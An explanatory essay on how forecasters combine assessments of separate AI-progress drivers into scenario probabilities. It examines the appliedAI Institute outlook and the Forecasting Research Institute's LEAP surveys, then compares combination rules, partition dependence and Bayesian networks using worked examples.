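# Combining drivers of AI progress into scenario probabilities: weights, swing factors and compounding effects

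## How assessments of separate drivers become scenario probabilities

Scenario forecasting of artificial intelligence describes a few possible futures for the technology and sometimes gives each one a probability. A ministry or company planning three years ahead cannot prepare for every course AI might take, so forecasters reduce the possibilities to a handful, such as progress levelling off, continuing much as before, or speeding up. Some forecasters arrive at the probabilities by assessing each driver of progress separately and then combining their assessments. Combining them is harder than it looks, because the separate assessments do not determine a probability until someone decides how they fit together.

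A *driver* is a factor that affects how fast AI capability advances and whose course over the forecast period is uncertain. A factor whose course is already known cannot help distinguish one future from another, even if it is very important to AI. A *scenario* is one of a small set of described futures.

A *driver-level assessment* is a judgement about how a single driver will develop. It can be in words (robotics will probably keep improving at its present rate) or in numbers (using invented figures, a 20% chance that robotics stalls, 60% that it keeps its pace and 20% that it accelerates). The *combination rule* is the procedure that turns these assessments into scenario probabilities. It can be a formula or a group discussion that continues until people agree on a number.

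### Compute, algorithms and data

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with more than 100 expert contributors, sets out the three usual drivers of AI progress: compute, algorithmic advances and data. Compute is the hardware, software and infrastructure that developers use to train and run AI systems. Algorithmic advances let developers get more performance out of the same compute, and sometimes make new abilities possible. For example, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests. Data is the material a model learns from, and both its quality and its amount matter.

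Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If that continued until 2030, developers could use roughly 3,000 times as much as today. Training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year. Algorithmic efficiency is estimated to improve between twofold and sixfold a year, and over five years that range widens to between 32-fold and almost 7,800-fold.

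These are growth rates of inputs, and a model trained on five times the compute is not five times as capable in any obvious sense. No one knows how long the growth will last. Bengio and colleagues consider it technically feasible until about 2030, but they report that experts disagree. Some expect current training methods to plateau, or shortages of data and energy to slow progress, while others expect AI systems to speed up AI research by taking over part of it.

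The same review presents four OECD scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Each comes with a "pathway", a short account of what the drivers would have to do. Progress stalls, for example, if larger training runs bring diminishing returns, compute runs short, investment falls sharply or no major algorithmic breakthrough arrives. It accelerates if scaling continues or quickens while algorithmic breakthroughs and AI coding assistants add to its effect. These pathways link drivers to scenarios only through narrative. Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible but give none of them a probability.

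The UK Government Office for Science also left estimates of likelihood outside the scope of its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). It built five scenarios from six "critical uncertainties", placing each uncertainty on a five-point scale. Only one of the six, capability, concerns the speed of AI progress itself. The others cover matters such as adoption, security and cooperation between states.

Its method goes back to a first edition from 2023. The office took five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. It removed the inconsistent ones, which left 13, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. Because this vote selects for usefulness rather than likelihood, assigning probabilities to the scenarios requires a further step.

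### The appliedAI outlook: three scenarios and four drivers

The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* takes that further step. The institute, a non-profit that does research and training on the use of AI, wrote the outlook for European policymakers and company leaders. The outlook describes three scenarios, called "projections", for the next 36 months. The institute chose that horizon because it thinks that beyond three years, capability, investment, talent and institutional response interact in ways too complex to plan for.

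The three scenarios are supposed to differ only in "capability speed", which the institute defines as how quickly AI systems become able to do more tasks reliably and become more dependable on complex ones. The definition excludes how governments regulate AI and how fast firms adopt it.

- In the plateau scenario AI systems become only marginally more capable than today's best models. They get cheaper, faster and somewhat more reliable, and most change comes from organisations learning to use what already exists.
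- Under continued pace, capability grows at about the rate of recent years. AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps, using software tools) handle multi-step work with moderate supervision.
- In the accelerated scenario gains build on each other, AI systems contribute to AI research, and very powerful general-purpose systems become possible within the period.

appliedAI Institute uses three tests to choose the drivers that will determine which scenario occurs. A driver must be highly uncertain within the 36 months, it must meaningfully affect how fast AI capabilities advance, and observers must be able to track it through measurable signals such as benchmark scores. The institute excludes regulation because, in its view, rules affect how people deploy AI more than how capable it becomes. It excludes the health of open-source AI on similar grounds, and misuse because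 it sees misuse as a consequence of capability.

The institute excludes compute, usually the first driver listed. It argues that companies have already made the decisions that matter, because a data centre takes two to four years to get from decision to operation, so most projects announced now will start up near the end of the period or after it. The institute therefore treats compute as a "baseline condition", a constraint that affects all three scenarios in much the same way. The reasoning is sound, because a factor that is the same in every scenario cannot help to choose among them.

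Compute is not one of the four drivers in the appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), but it still has some influence on the result. The growth of compute infrastructure is a signal under the first driver, architectures, and the written assessment of that driver relies on OpenAI's plans for gigawatts of new data-centre capacity. In its final reasoning, the web edition also includes investment of more than $600 billion in 2026 among the reasons for thinking a plateau unlikely. Readers cannot tell how much compute influences the result in either place.

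Four drivers pass the tests. For each one, appliedAI Institute describes what the three scenarios would look like:

| Driver | Plateau | Continued pace | Accelerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architectures and training methods | Scaling and refinement bring smaller and smaller gains | Steady engineering gains within current methods | Scaling brings surprising gains, or a new kind of architecture succeeds |
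| Agents | Useful for narrow tasks, under close supervision | Practical for bounded company workflows, with hours of autonomous work | Agents run substantial processes end to end while people set the goals |
| Research automation | AI helps with coding, but human researchers remain the bottleneck | Research cycles shorten; AI's part stays supervised and bounded | AI designs experiments and tests hypotheses, and better AI speeds up further AI |
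| Robotics | Humanoid robots stay in controlled settings | More than 50,000 units a year worldwide, at $20,000–30,000 each | More than 100,000 units a year, at under $20,000 by 2028 |

Research automation means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. The institute's name for this driver also covers software engineering in general.

Data has no row of its own and appears under architectures, as one of the things developers scale. Two of the rows are odd choices for drivers. The institute counts "agentic execution" among the abilities whose improvement makes up AI advancement, so better agents are at least partly what it wants to forecast. Robotics, which it defines by how fast AI capability turns into autonomy in the physical world, looks even more like a result. Both can also feed back into the speed of progress, because capable agents can do research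 work and robots in use produce data that can improve models. Still, the outlook puts measures of progress and causes of progress in the same list.

### From words to 5, 50 and 45 per cent

Each row of the table contains a question with three possible answers, so a numerical assessment of a driver would consist of three percentages that add up to 100. appliedAI Institute instead assesses the four drivers in short paragraphs of prose, and neither the chapter on drivers nor the web edition gives a percentage for any of them.

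For architectures, the institute concludes that continued pace and acceleration both have "substantial weight". For agents, it finds strong support for continued pace as the baseline, with a significant probability of acceleration. For research automation, it concludes that the probability of acceleration has risen significantly, citing the AI company Anthropic, which reports that its coding tool Claude Code writes about 90% of its code. For robotics, it takes continued pace as the baseline and considers acceleration more likely if there are breakthroughs in batteries, dexterity and autonomy.

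These verdicts differ in form. Those on architectures and agents indicate roughly where most of the probability lies. The one on research automation describes a rise in probability without giving the starting figure. The more optimistic half of the robotics verdict depends on something that has not happened yet. Averaging the four would require converting them to a common form first, and the institute does not show such a conversion.

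The institute combines the drivers by "structured judgment", which it describes as "not a mechanical formula, but a transparent reasoning process". It considers each driver's current state and direction. It weights the drivers "roughly equally", but gives no numbers for how much each one counts. It calls research automation the key "swing factor" between continued pace and acceleration, because progress there could speed up everything else. It publishes point estimates, single numbers without a range, for clarity in decision-making, while acknowledging substantial uncertainty.

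The result is 5% for plateau, 50% for continued pace and 45% for acceleration.

appliedAI Institute supplies reasons for each figure. A plateau, it argues, would require all four drivers to reverse at once. Continued pace is the most conservative extension of present trends. For acceleration it cites the evidence on research automation, new architectures and robotics, but the first reason on its list is that leading figures at AI companies publicly expect very powerful systems between 2026 and 2028. That belongs to none of the four drivers. It is a forecast by other people, about the outcome itself, and it must have entered the estimate at the last stage, alongside the drivers rather than through them.

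Relying on judgement is not a flaw in itself, since a formula's results also depend on guesswork if its inputs are guesses. The institute is also open about not having used a formula. Still, "transparent" slightly overstates what readers can check. They can follow the reasons and disagree with them, but they cannot recompute the probabilities or see how much they would change if one driver looked different. Someone who accepted all four assessments in full could assign probabilities of 5, 65 and 30 percent without contradicting any of them.

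It is also unclear who, beyond appliedAI Institute's staff, makes or reviews the estimates. The institute states that people estimate the probabilities, while AI systems scan publications, extract benchmark results and draft updates to support them. It lists expert-panel validation of significant updates as a safeguard, but in its section on the panel, it describes the panel as not yet set up.

AI has a more visible role in the web edition, where appliedAI Institute uses AI-based methods to monitor signals, find news and write the current reading of each signal. Human experts at the institute review the results. Each reading has a level of confidence and a label such as "Trending toward P3" (P3 is the accelerated scenario) or "Stable / Watching". These labels are also verbal, and the page does not convert them into percentages.

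The web edition is version 1.0, from March 2026, and lists 6 August 2026 as the date of both its last update and its last expert review. No later version seems to have appeared. Its probabilities are the same as in the PDF study (5, 50 and 45 percent), and some of its readings, including the top score on a widely used software engineering test, still date from early 2026. The experts may have reviewed the probabilities and found no reason to change them. Their estimates may also have shifted slightly without this being reported, since the institute promises to publish an explanation only for changes of more than five percentage points.

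### What the case leaves open

It is unclear what event the 45% refers to. appliedAI Institute calls its scenarios "mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive", which suggests that exactly one will come true, but in the same sentence it says that one will "most closely describe" what happens, which suggests a judgement of resemblance. The Government Office for Science tells readers to expect elements of all its scenarios. It is also unclear whether the 36 months began in March 2026 or with the latest update, and who would decide at the end which description had fitted best.

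The term "structured judgment" describes a process but doesn't specify the rule for combining drivers. For example, if robotics stalled while research automation took off, the stall could partly offset the takeoff or hardly matter, depending on the rule.

It is also unclear in what sense the four drivers count "equally". Continued pace and acceleration together have a 95% probability, and according to the institute, which of the two occurs depends above all on one driver.

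The institute already uses these numbers to label its proposed policy measures, some with 95% and others with 45%. It is unclear whether a reader who thought the 45% should be 30% would have reason to act differently.

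## What the probability of a scenario refers to

A probability needs an event, something that by an agreed date has either happened or not. Rain tomorrow is such an event, so a forecast of a 45% chance of rain can be checked. One day's weather can't show whether 45% was right, but if a forecaster says 45% on a hundred days and it rains on about 45 of them, her forecasts are well calibrated. Without a defined event, nobody can check forecasts this way or tell whether two people who say 45% and 30% disagree, because they may have different things in mind.

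For scenario probabilities to add up to 100%, the scenarios must be mutually exclusive and cover every case. They also need stated boundaries, so that two people independently assessing the same world in the same year would assign it to the same scenario. The appliedAI Institute claims that its three scenarios are mutually exclusive and cover every case, but the boundaries between them are harder to determine, even where it gives figures. For example, if manufacturers sold 60,000 humanoid robots a year at $18,000 each, sales would be too low to fit the institute's description of robotics under accelerated progress, and the price would be too low to fit its description under continued pace.

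Mixed outcomes cause more trouble than gaps of that kind. Four drivers with three possible courses each can combine in 81 ways, and in only three of the 81 do all the drivers take the same course. An example with invented percentages shows how much this matters:

| Driver | Plateau | Continued pace | Accelerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architectures | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Agents | 5 | 55 | 40 |
| Research automation | 5 | 45 | 50 |
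| Robotics | 20 | 60 | 20 |

Suppose "the accelerated scenario happens" means that all four drivers accelerate. Its probability then can't be higher than 20%, because robotics accelerates in only 20% of cases. By the same reasoning, plateau has a probability of at most 5% and continued pace at most 45%. Together that is at most 70%, so on this strict reading there is at least a 30% chance that the drivers go different ways and none of the three scenarios happens. This holds however the drivers are related to each other.

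The usual way to make scenarios cover every possible world is to ask which one *fits best*, since every world, ties aside, resembles one description more than the others. Each probability then refers to all the worlds closest to a description, not just those that match it. Suppose a single number could express the speed of progress, with plateau at 0, continued pace at 1 and acceleration at 2. Every world above 1.5 would count as accelerated, including many that fall well short of the description. If the writers made the accelerated story more dramatic and moved it to 3, the boundary would move to 2 and the scenario would become less probable, even though nobody had changed their mind about AI. A company that reads "45% accelerated" as a 45% chance of the world in the description will overestimate that chance.

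Best fit also requires someone to judge the fit, and the appliedAI Institute doesn't name anyone.

### A panel that forecasts its own verdict

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, specified who would judge the outcome of its AI scenarios. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers, as well as members of the public and "superforecasters", who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. In the first wave, in the summer of 2025, the institute described three states that AI might reach by the end of 2030.

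The scenario descriptions are unusually concrete. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all such jobs of up to five days, and in the rapid one, no human freelancer can outperform it. The descriptions also cover novels, laboratories, driverless cars and household robots. An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a professional and costs no more than one, whether or not it has been adopted. Because AI might progress slowly in some of these areas and quickly in others, the institute asked respondents to choose the scenario that fitted best overall. It will determine the outcome in December 2030 by asking the panel, or a similar one, which scenario best matches progress to date.

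The survey asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) instead reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios themselves. It said the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one, which leaves 49% for the moderate scenario. The institute used averages here because medians need not add up to 100.

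A share of votes is not a probability, since a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that she will win. Critics made this point on an online forum within weeks of the report's publication in November 2025.

The size of the gap depends on what a respondent thinks of the panel. Let *p* be her probability that progress will really be rapid, *a* the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if it were, and *b* the share who would choose it anyway if it were not. The share she should expect is

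*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

This is sure to equal *p* only if the whole panel would be right in both cases, with *a* at 100% and *b* at zero. Otherwise it equals *p* only when the two kinds of error cancel out. In an invented example, a panelist called Anna gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She expects 95% of the panel to call progress rapid if it is, and 15% to call it rapid if it isn't. Her answer should be 9.5 + 13.5 = 23%. Another panelist, Ben, gives rapid progress a 30% chance, but expects only 65% of the panel to call it rapid if it is, and 5% if it isn't. His answer is 19.5 + 3.5, which is also 23%, although he thinks rapid progress is three times as likely as Anna does.

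Few respondents are likely to have done this arithmetic. The scenario descriptions run to several pages, and the question is at the top. One superforecaster on the panel later acknowledged that he had misread it. Some people probably answered with a probability and others with a share, so the published average mixes the two in unknown proportions. Murphy and colleagues dropped a different question, on AI in schools, because so many respondents had misinterpreted it. The same report contains another 23%, the proportion of experts whose median forecast has AI scoring at least 90% on a hard mathematics test by 2030. A hurried reader could easily take this count of experts for the same kind of number as the others.

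Researchers at the institute asked about the panel rather than directly about the world because they wanted to score forecasts, and people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. They also argued that this separates a stubborn respondent's own verdict from that of his peers. At first they defended calling the results probabilities, arguing that a vote by experts is a recognised way to settle questions that have no objective answer. They were quicker to accept that the report should have included the words "best matching". By early December 2025 they had changed the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. They maintained that the point did not greatly affect the report's main findings.

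That last claim seems fair for a report with 18 questions, most of which have nothing to do with panel votes. It is less reassuring for anyone who wants scenario probabilities, because the panel question came closest to supplying them. The argument from scoring is a good reason to have a panel as judge, but it doesn't require a forecast of vote shares. The institute could have asked how likely it is that *more than half* of the panel will choose "rapid". For Anna and Ben, a majority would choose it in a rapid world and not otherwise, so she would answer 10% and he would answer 30%. Asking about a majority removes most of the distortion, as long as people trust the panel's overall judgment.

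The critics also complained that the slow scenario already contained a great deal of progress. It includes robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, and respondents had no option for a future in which AI barely improves. One of the researchers replied that choosing the best fit solves this, because a respondent who expects less than the slow scenario can still pick it as the nearest. He added that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Both replies are reasonable, and together they show that an outsider can learn little from the 28%, which covers people who expect stagnation as well as people who expect large gains. Murphy and colleagues summarised it as progress that will "plateau at close-to-current levels".

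### What later waves asked

LEAP asked about the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios again in a wave that ran from 9 February to 2 March 2026. The median probabilities from 231 experts were about 24% for slow, 50% for moderate and 20% for rapid. The earlier figure for rapid, 23%, was an average of expected vote shares rather than a median of probabilities, so the drop to 20% doesn't show that experts grew more cautious about rapid progress.

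The choice of experts may matter too. Another survey, which ran from October 2025 to the end of February 2026 and included more economists, produced medians of 30% for the slow scenario, 50% for moderate and 10% for rapid. The probability for the rapid scenario was half that in the other survey, a big difference that may come from the mix of professions or from the timing. It isn't possible to separate the two effects using these figures.

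In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute used a majority rule for a related question. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the question, which asked for the probability that more than 50% of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human work.

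The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of ever happening. If it does happen, the median expert put the chance that it comes by 2039 at 25%, by 2050 at 50%, and by 2065 at 75%. Multiplying these by 80% gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. These results are rough, because the medians may come from different people. The summary "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the condition that AGI happens at all, and so implies a 50% chance by 2050 instead of 40%.

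Some questions in the same wave needed no panel to judge them. One was about a test by METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long the tasks take human experts. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best system would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model. Forecasters can learn from a question like that within weeks, but it covers only a small part of what people mean by accelerated progress. Events that are easier to check usually capture less of the scenario.

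At the other end is the institute's question about how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040, on a scale that runs from a product like a brand of windscreen wipers to the rise of humans. Murphy and colleagues asked for probabilities but announced in advance that they would never resolve the question, because the matter is "inherently subjective". When LEAP repeated the question nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts' average expected level had risen from 7.86 to 8.06. Because the same people answered both times, we can learn something about opinion from that shift, but never whether they were right.

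### How the list of scenarios changes the numbers

People can assign different probabilities to even a well-defined event depending on which other categories are listed with it. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, call this *partition dependence*. A partition divides all the possibilities into categories. In their basic design, different groups judge the same uncertain matter, but each group gets a different partition. If people were reporting settled beliefs, an event would get the same probability whether it appeared as one category or as several.

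Across five studies, Fox and Clemen found that people's probability estimates leaned towards equal shares for whatever categories they were shown. They think people start by giving every category the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. The effect appeared with separate events and with ranges of a continuous quantity. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis, who elicit such estimates professionally, showed it too.

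Fox and Clemen concluded that explanations defending the respondents could not fully account for the effect. One such explanation is that a category's presence on a list suggests that whoever wrote the list takes it seriously, so it makes sense to raise its probability a little. Another is that people may forget possibilities that nobody mentions.

A simple formula gives a feel for the size. Let a person's answer be a mixture of 60% real belief and 40% equal shares (both figures are invented, and real people will differ). Suppose she believes what the architectures row above says, 10% for plateau, 60% for continued pace and 30% for acceleration. With three categories, equal shares are 33.3% each, and her answer for plateau comes to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 33.3, or about 19%. With four categories the equal share drops to 25%, but whichever end of the range has two categories receives it twice:

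| Her answers, in per cent | Three scenarios | Slow end split in two | Fast end split in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower than the trend | 19 | 26 | 16 |
| On trend | 49 | 46 | 46 |
| Faster than the trend | 31 | 28 | 38 |

Her belief is the same in every column. The chance of faster progress still moves from 28% to 38%, just because someone chose to describe two kinds of acceleration and not two kinds of slowdown. (Splitting a driver in two can distort an average as well, but through its weight.)

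Published scenario sets differ in how many of their scenarios fall below the present trend. The OECD has two out of four, one in which progress stalls and one in which it slows, while the appliedAI Institute has one out of three, a plateau. Someone with no opinion who gave each scenario equal probability would put the chance of below-trend progress at 50% using the OECD's list and 33% using the institute's.

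The institute gave plateau 5%, far below a third, so its staff were clearly not just assigning equal shares. It is hard to guess whether they would still have given acceleration 45% in total if they had divided it into, say, "somewhat faster" and "runaway". LEAP's experts also depart from equal thirds. Most favour the middle scenario, though this may reflect a different bias, a tendency to favour the middle of any three-point list.

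A forecaster can easily check for the effect by giving each half of the respondents a different list, then comparing the total probability each half assigns to the same outcomes. Another option is to use no list. For most of LEAP's numerical questions, respondents give low, middle and high estimates of a quantity, such as the share of working hours in which people use AI, and researchers can set the category boundaries afterwards. This only works for things that can be measured on a scale.

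### Should scenarios have probabilities at all?

Many scenario writers prefer to avoid these problems by giving no probabilities, as the OECD and the UK Government Office for Science did.

Climate researchers have disagreed about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions without probabilities. Stephen Schneider (2001) objected in *What Is "Dangerous" Climate Change?* that policymakers need to know how likely severe warming is, and that if experts refuse to estimate this, users with less knowledge will make their own estimates. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic (2001), who had worked on the scenarios, replied in *Identifying Dangers in an Uncertain Climate* that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated measurement, which is impossible for the future of society.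 Emissions depend on choices people have yet to make, so they argued that a scenario describes what follows *if* people choose in a certain way. They thought expert probabilities would hide the uncertainty behind numbers that have no solid basis.

Each election happens only once, yet people forecast elections with probabilities that others can score, so being unique does not stop a scenario from having a probability. Superforecasters earned the name in tournaments on such one-off questions, and Murphy and colleagues cite evidence that their accuracy persisted over several years. Measuring that accuracy requires many forecasts, not repeats of the same event. But those tournaments mostly covered clear events in the near future, so a good record in them is weak evidence that forecasters can judge which scenario will best fit 2030.

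The argument from choice is stronger, but its strength depends on who is using the probability. A government deciding whether to adopt a climate policy gains little from an estimate of how likely it is to do so. A mid-sized manufacturer has practically no influence on how fast AI develops, so it can treat the decisions of AI companies as external events. A large AI company, or a government that could restrict one, is closer to the government in the climate example, because its own decisions can affect how fast AI develops.

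LEAP's 23% is a fair example of the false precision that Grübler and Nakicenovic feared. It reached readers as a probability, and outsiders were the ones who noticed that it was something else. They could notice because they had a number and a written question to compare it with. A word like "plausible" is harder to check, because one reader can take it to mean 5% and another 50% without either discovering the difference.

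Schneider's claim that users will supply their own odds fits well with partition dependence, which also suggests that those odds will lean towards equal shares across the listed scenarios, though the list's writers may have drawn it up for quite different reasons. His claim that experts would do better is less secure. In LEAP's February 2026 wave, the general public gave median probabilities of 28% for slow, 49% for moderate and 20% for rapid progress, almost the same as the experts. The public may be well informed, or everyone may give similar answers when shown three boxes with the same labels. Nobody can tell until 2030 whether the experts' numbers were better.

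A middle course is to ask what would follow under each scenario separately from how likely the scenario is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked many of its questions this way in its survey of May and June 2026, to estimate how much risk rapid progress would add. The February wave did the same for the economy. The median expert expected the US economy to grow by 2.3% in 2030 if AI progress is slow, 3.0% if it is moderate and 4.0% if it is rapid. These are "if" statements of the kind Grübler and Nakicenovic wanted, and they seem to be steadier than the scenario probabilities. In the survey with more economists, rapid progress received half the probability it did in LEAP, but the median growth figure for that scenario was 3.5%, not far from LEAP's.

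A treasury that needs one growth figure for its budget has to weight the three growth rates, and choosing the middle one is also a way of weighting them. Someone testing whether a pension fund would survive each scenario doesn't need the weights.

The case for assigning probabilities is stronger for some scenario sets than for others. The OECD's four scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI advances, and they could be given probabilities if someone defined the boundaries between them and chose a judge to decide which one had occurred. The Government Office for Science was right not to assign probabilities to its five scenarios. Its method leaves out other consistent combinations of outcomes that are still possible, so probabilities for the five that added up to 100% would be wrong.

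## Rules for combining several drivers

The same driver-level assessments can produce very different scenario probabilities, depending on the combination rule. In the example with four drivers, the invented percentages for plateau, continued pace and accelerated progress are, in that order, 10/60/30 for architectures, 5/55/40 for agents, 5/45/50 for research automation and 20/60/20 for robotics. We assume for now that the drivers are independent, so learning how one develops would not change the odds for the others. The probability of any combination of courses is then the product of the separate probabilities.

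### Four rules, one set of numbers

The simplest rule is to take the equally weighted average of the drivers' probabilities. The probability of acceleration is then (30 + 40 + 50 + 20) / 4 = 35%. The same calculation gives 10% for plateau and 55% for continued pace.

Averaging looks neutral, but it is exactly right only in a peculiar sort of world. Suppose a single driver settles the pace of AI, and a forecaster has no idea which of the four it is. She should then give each driver a one-in-four chance of being the one that matters, and the average follows. Hardly anyone thinks AI works like that, so the average is better understood as a compromise between views of how it does work. (Unequal weights would give a different compromise.)

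Another rule sets overall progress to the pace of the slowest driver. This treats every driver as necessary, with none able to make up for another. Acceleration then requires all four drivers to accelerate, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.012, or 1.2%. A plateau happens if any driver plateaus. The chance that none does is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.650, so the probability of a plateau is 35.0%, and the remaining 63.8% is the probability of continued pace.

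The slowest-driver rule is very sensitive to the number of drivers listed. Without robotics, the chance of a plateau would be 18.8% and the chance of acceleration 6%. Adding a driver can only slow the projected progress, however promising the driver is.

If the fastest driver sets the overall pace, progress accelerates when any one driver does. This rule treats the drivers as substitutes, so one can stall without slowing progress as long as another keeps going. The chance that no driver accelerates is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.168, which leaves 83.2% for acceleration. A plateau requires all four drivers to plateau together, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.00005, or 0.005%. Continued pace gets the remaining 16.8%.

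The appliedAI Institute thinks a plateau is unlikely because all four drivers would have to reverse at once, which is the plateau half of this rule. Yet the institute gives a plateau a 5% probability, a thousand times what the rule gives in the example. Four independent drivers would each need about a 47% chance of plateauing to do so together 5% of the time, and none of the institute's verdicts implies a chance close to that. The 5% makes sense if the drivers tend to stall together, or if the institute added some probability in case its reasoning was wrong.

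Under the remaining rule, AI progress accelerates only if research automation accelerates and at least one of architectures and agents does too. Someone might choose this rule because they think automated researchers need either better methods to build on or agents capable enough to run the experiments. The probability that at least one of architectures and agents accelerates is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58, and multiplying by 0.5 for research automation gives 29%. Robotics does not affect the result.

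This rule leaves 71% for the other two scenarios, and splitting it between them requires a further condition. For example, if the plateau scenario meant that architectures and research automation both plateau, it would get 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5%, and continued pace would get the remaining 70.5%.

| Rule | Plateau | Continued pace | Accelerated | Sort of world it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 10 | 55 | 35 | One driver decides, nobody knows which |
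| Slowest driver decides | 35.0 | 63.8 | 1.2 | Every driver is necessary |
| Fastest driver decides | 0.005 | 16.8 | 83.2 | Any driver is sufficient |
| Research automation with architectures or agents | – | 71 (including plateau) | 29 | Automation needs something to work with |

Raising agents' chance of accelerating from 40% to 45% moves the average by little more than one percentage point, while the overall probability of acceleration ranges from 1.2% to 83.2% depending on the rule. For the slowest-driver rule to give 35%, as the average does, each driver would need about a 77% chance of accelerating.

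The rule above averages the drivers' *probabilities*. Another option is to average their *speeds* on the earlier scale of 0, 1 and 2, and call a world accelerated if the average is above 1.5 and a plateau if it is below 0.5. Acceleration then requires three drivers to accelerate and the fourth to at least keep pace, which has a probability of 9.9%. The probability of a plateau falls to 0.15%, and that of continued pace is about 90%, because fast and slow drivers cancel out.

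That result depends heavily on how worlds with an average of exactly 1.5 are classified. These are mostly worlds where two drivers accelerate and two keep pace, and their combined probability is 24%. The chance of acceleration is 34% if they count as acceleration and 10% if they don't.

### The law of total probability

Suppose architectures keep their pace, agents and research automation accelerate, and robotics plateaus. This combination has a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 2.4% under every rule, and the rules differ only in which scenario they assign it to. The slowest-driver rule counts it as a plateau, while the fastest-driver and research-automation rules count it as acceleration. Averaging the probabilities assigns half of the 2.4% to acceleration and a quarter to each of the other two scenarios.

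All the rules are special cases of the law of total probability:

P(*S*) = Σ P(*S* | *c*) × P(*c*)

Here *S* is a scenario and *c* is a combination of courses, one for each driver. P(*c*) is the probability of that combination, and P(*S* | *c*) is the probability of the scenario given that combination. Σ means the sum over all combinations.

Under the slowest-driver rule, one of the 81 possible combinations counts as acceleration, 15 as continued pace and 65 as plateau. Under the fastest-driver rule, 65 count as acceleration, 15 as continued pace and one as plateau. Both rules set P(*S* | *c*) to either 0% or 100%, but a forecaster unsure about the world described above could give it a 60% chance of counting as accelerated.

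The formula separates two questions that are easily confused. P(*c*) depends on what will happen to agents, robots and the other drivers, while P(*S* | *c*) depends on how those drivers produce AI progress and where the boundaries between the scenarios lie. People who disagree about the final percentage can then find out which of the two they disagree about. The appliedAI Institute's "structured judgment" covers both at once, which is one reason outsiders can't reconstruct its 45%.

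Filling in the whole formula takes a lot of work. Each of the 81 combinations needs a probability for all three scenarios, and since these add up to 100%, two numbers per combination are enough, or 162 in total. P(*c*) takes eight numbers if the drivers are independent (two per driver), but 80 if they are not. A fifth driver raises the number of combinations to 243, and ten drivers raise it to 59,049. Several methods reduce the work by making simplifying assumptions.

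### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities in which arrows show what depends directly on what. Each quantity has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities that point to it. Leaving out an arrow means assuming there is no direct dependence, and makes a table smaller.

In the running example, a forecaster could add intermediate quantities between the drivers and the scenario. Architectures and agents might determine the quality of AI systems. That quality and research automation might determine the speed of digital progress, which, with robotics, would determine the scenario. If each intermediate quantity also has three levels, each of the three tables has nine rows and needs 18 numbers, for a total of 54, a third of the original 162.

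This network is simpler because it assumes that once we know the quality of AI systems, it no longer matters whether architectures or agents produced it. If better architectures helped automated research in some way that better agents didn't, the network would leave that out.

Large networks still take a lot of work to build. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 1999) describes building one with two cancer specialists to help choose treatments for tumours of the oesophagus. Drawing the diagram took about two years, with a two-hour interview every two or three weeks. The part covering the tumour and its spread had 40 quantities and needed about a thousand probabilities. Without the network's structure it would have needed far more, because 40 quantities with just two possible values each can combine in more than a trillion ways.

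Patient records and published research supplied almost none of the thousand numbers, so the two doctors had to estimate them. Standard techniques were too slow, or asked the doctors to imagine a hundred patients with a rare set of symptoms. The team then wrote each question out as a short description of a patient, beside a scale marked with both numbers and words. The doctors answered 150 to 200 questions an hour this way. (The words needed care: oncologists avoid telling patients that anything is "impossible", so these two used "improbable" for chances of 5% or less, where other people had meant about 15%.)

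At that speed, the 162 numbers for four AI drivers would take about an hour, so for a short list of drivers, the task is easier than the number of questions suggests. The doctors could answer quickly because the descriptions reminded them of patients they had treated. But nobody has seen a world in which research automation took off while architectures plateaued. An expert asked about 81 hypothetical worlds will probably fall back on a simple rule, and it would be quicker to ask her for that rule directly.

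van der Gaag and colleagues had a sensible way of limiting the effort. They told the doctors that rough answers would do at first, and planned to test which ones affected the network's results most, so that they could refine those later.

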